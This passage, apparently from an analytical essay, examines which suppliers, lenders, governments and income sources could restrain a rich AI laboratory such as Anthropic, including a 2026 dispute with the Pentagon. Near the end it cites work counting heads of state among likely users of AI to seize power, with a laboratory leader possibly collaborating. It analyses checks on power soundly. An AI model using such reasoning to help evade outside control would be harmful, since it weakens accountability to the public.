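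Some suppliers have even more to lose because they are also shareholders. Amazon and Google each owned a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Cutting off Anthropic's compute would destroy much of that value, so they would probably hesitate, or try to replace its leaders quietly first. In 2023 Microsoft, which was both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it, used its influence to bring the chief executive back. But Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and a competitor might welcome a reason to cut off its compute.

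A rich enough laboratory could buy its own chips and data centres instead of renting them. Nobody could then switch off the machines by ending a lease, and the chips would keep working for years. The laboratory would still have to buy from the few companies that make advanced chips whenever it needed to replace or add to its own, so suppliers could limit its growth more easily than they could disrupt its existing operations.

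Lenders have the least influence over a laboratory that pays on time. They have no votes and can normally demand early repayment only if the borrower breaks the loan's terms, but they can charge more for new loans or refuse them. A laboratory without debt would not have to satisfy lenders, but Anthropic still does when it wants to borrow, because its credit rating, according to thezvi, is BB+, one step below the level that cautious lenders prefer.

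A self-funded laboratory would also depend on governments for things it can't always replace by spending more. Data centres need grid connections, or permits for their own generators. American export controls limit which chips DeepSeek can buy, however much money it raises.

A dispute in 2026 shows the reach and limits of this power. In February the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company restricted military use of its technology. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March. A judge in California ruled for the company, a judge in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case, and both sides are appealing. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, so the designation did not visibly harm its finances. An order cutting off its electricity or chips would have been much more serious.

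Governments may not always restrain a laboratory, though. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to use AI to seize power, and a laboratory's leader might be working with one.

Whom a laboratory has to satisfy also depends on how it earns its income. A laboratory funded by trading would not need customers, but it would need brokers, banks and access to markets. Regulators can take that access away, as India's did from Jane Street. A laboratory that ran its own businesses would need clients and payment companies. In either case, others could cut off its income much sooner than Anthropic's investors could make the company run out of money.
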